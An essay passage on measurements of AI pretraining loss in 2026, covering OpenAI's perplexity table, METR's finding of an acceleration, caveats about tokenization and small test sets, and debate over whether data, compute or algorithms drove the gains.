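A learned prior can also be hard to override. When Karpathy was writing nanochat, a small chatbot program, he replaced a standard component for coordinating processors with his own code. The AI coding assistants he tried in 2025 kept trying to use the standard component. thezvi thinks it was reasonable for them to expect it, since almost nobody writes that part by hand, but faults them for not dropping that expectation when told.

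### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published measurements of how well the company's models predict text before any later training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* uses a fixed set of code from the company's own codebase, which it keeps out of the training data. The measure is:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability of the correct next token)

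A value of zero would mean perfect prediction. The table also gives the perplexity, which is e raised to this value. The Microsoft result comes from thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 | 0.819 | 2.27 |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 |

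*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the losses OpenAI recorded for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a factor between four and ten.

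Some of the change may come from how OpenAI measured the loss. thezvi mentions a concern that early models tokenized text differently from later ones. If a new scheme uses longer tokens, each is harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even though the model is no worse. That could have hidden progress around 2024 and exaggerated the contrast with 2026, but it would not explain a fall in loss among models that share a scheme. The test set is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact.

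Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Conversely, Techkoll reports that two capability indexes show no break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's researchers suggest that the indexes also depend on how well models use long written reasoning, which can improve while the loss hardly changes. So pretraining supplied a starting point, and practice with rewards produced some of the largest later gains, as Karpathy had proposed. Sutton's kind of learning contributes more to capability than the name "language model" implies, although people still design most of the tasks and rewards.

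### More data or better use of it?

More parameters or more text can lower a model's loss even if the model learns no more from each word. Under the Chinchilla law, halving the data penalty without changing the method takes about 12 times as much text (2^(1/0.28)). Choosing text that resembles the test set would also lower the loss. Pachocki's post does not separate these causes or give the amount of text each model was trained on.

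OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation of its research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a similar but less dramatic account, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research and a stock of unused computing power at once. This fits the long flat stretch in the record, since thezvi notes that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 on this measure. A sudden release of delayed progress would look like an acceleration even if the pace of research had not changed.

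The evidence from Anthropic points more strongly to better methods. In December, its chief science officer published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and METR finds a less distinct acceleration there than at OpenAI. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said much of the recent improvement came from algorithms, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR also ruled out extra computing power as the cause of a roughly twofold speed-up in the capability scores of Anthropic's models.

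These statements are about computational efficiency, however, and a method can save computation while using just as much text. Patel thinks better data drove most progress, because open models had been catching up with closed ones within about four months. A rival can use a leading model's public service to copy its answers, but not its training methods. The argument is suggestive, although rivals can also learn those methods by reading published research and hiring people who know them.

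OpenAI's record therefore shows that pretraining improved quickly in 2026, and research probably contributed along with more computation. It does not show whether the models came closer to learning from as little text as a person does. To measure that, researchers would have to keep the training text fixed and compare old methods with new ones, as Kim and colleagues did with 200 million tokens.
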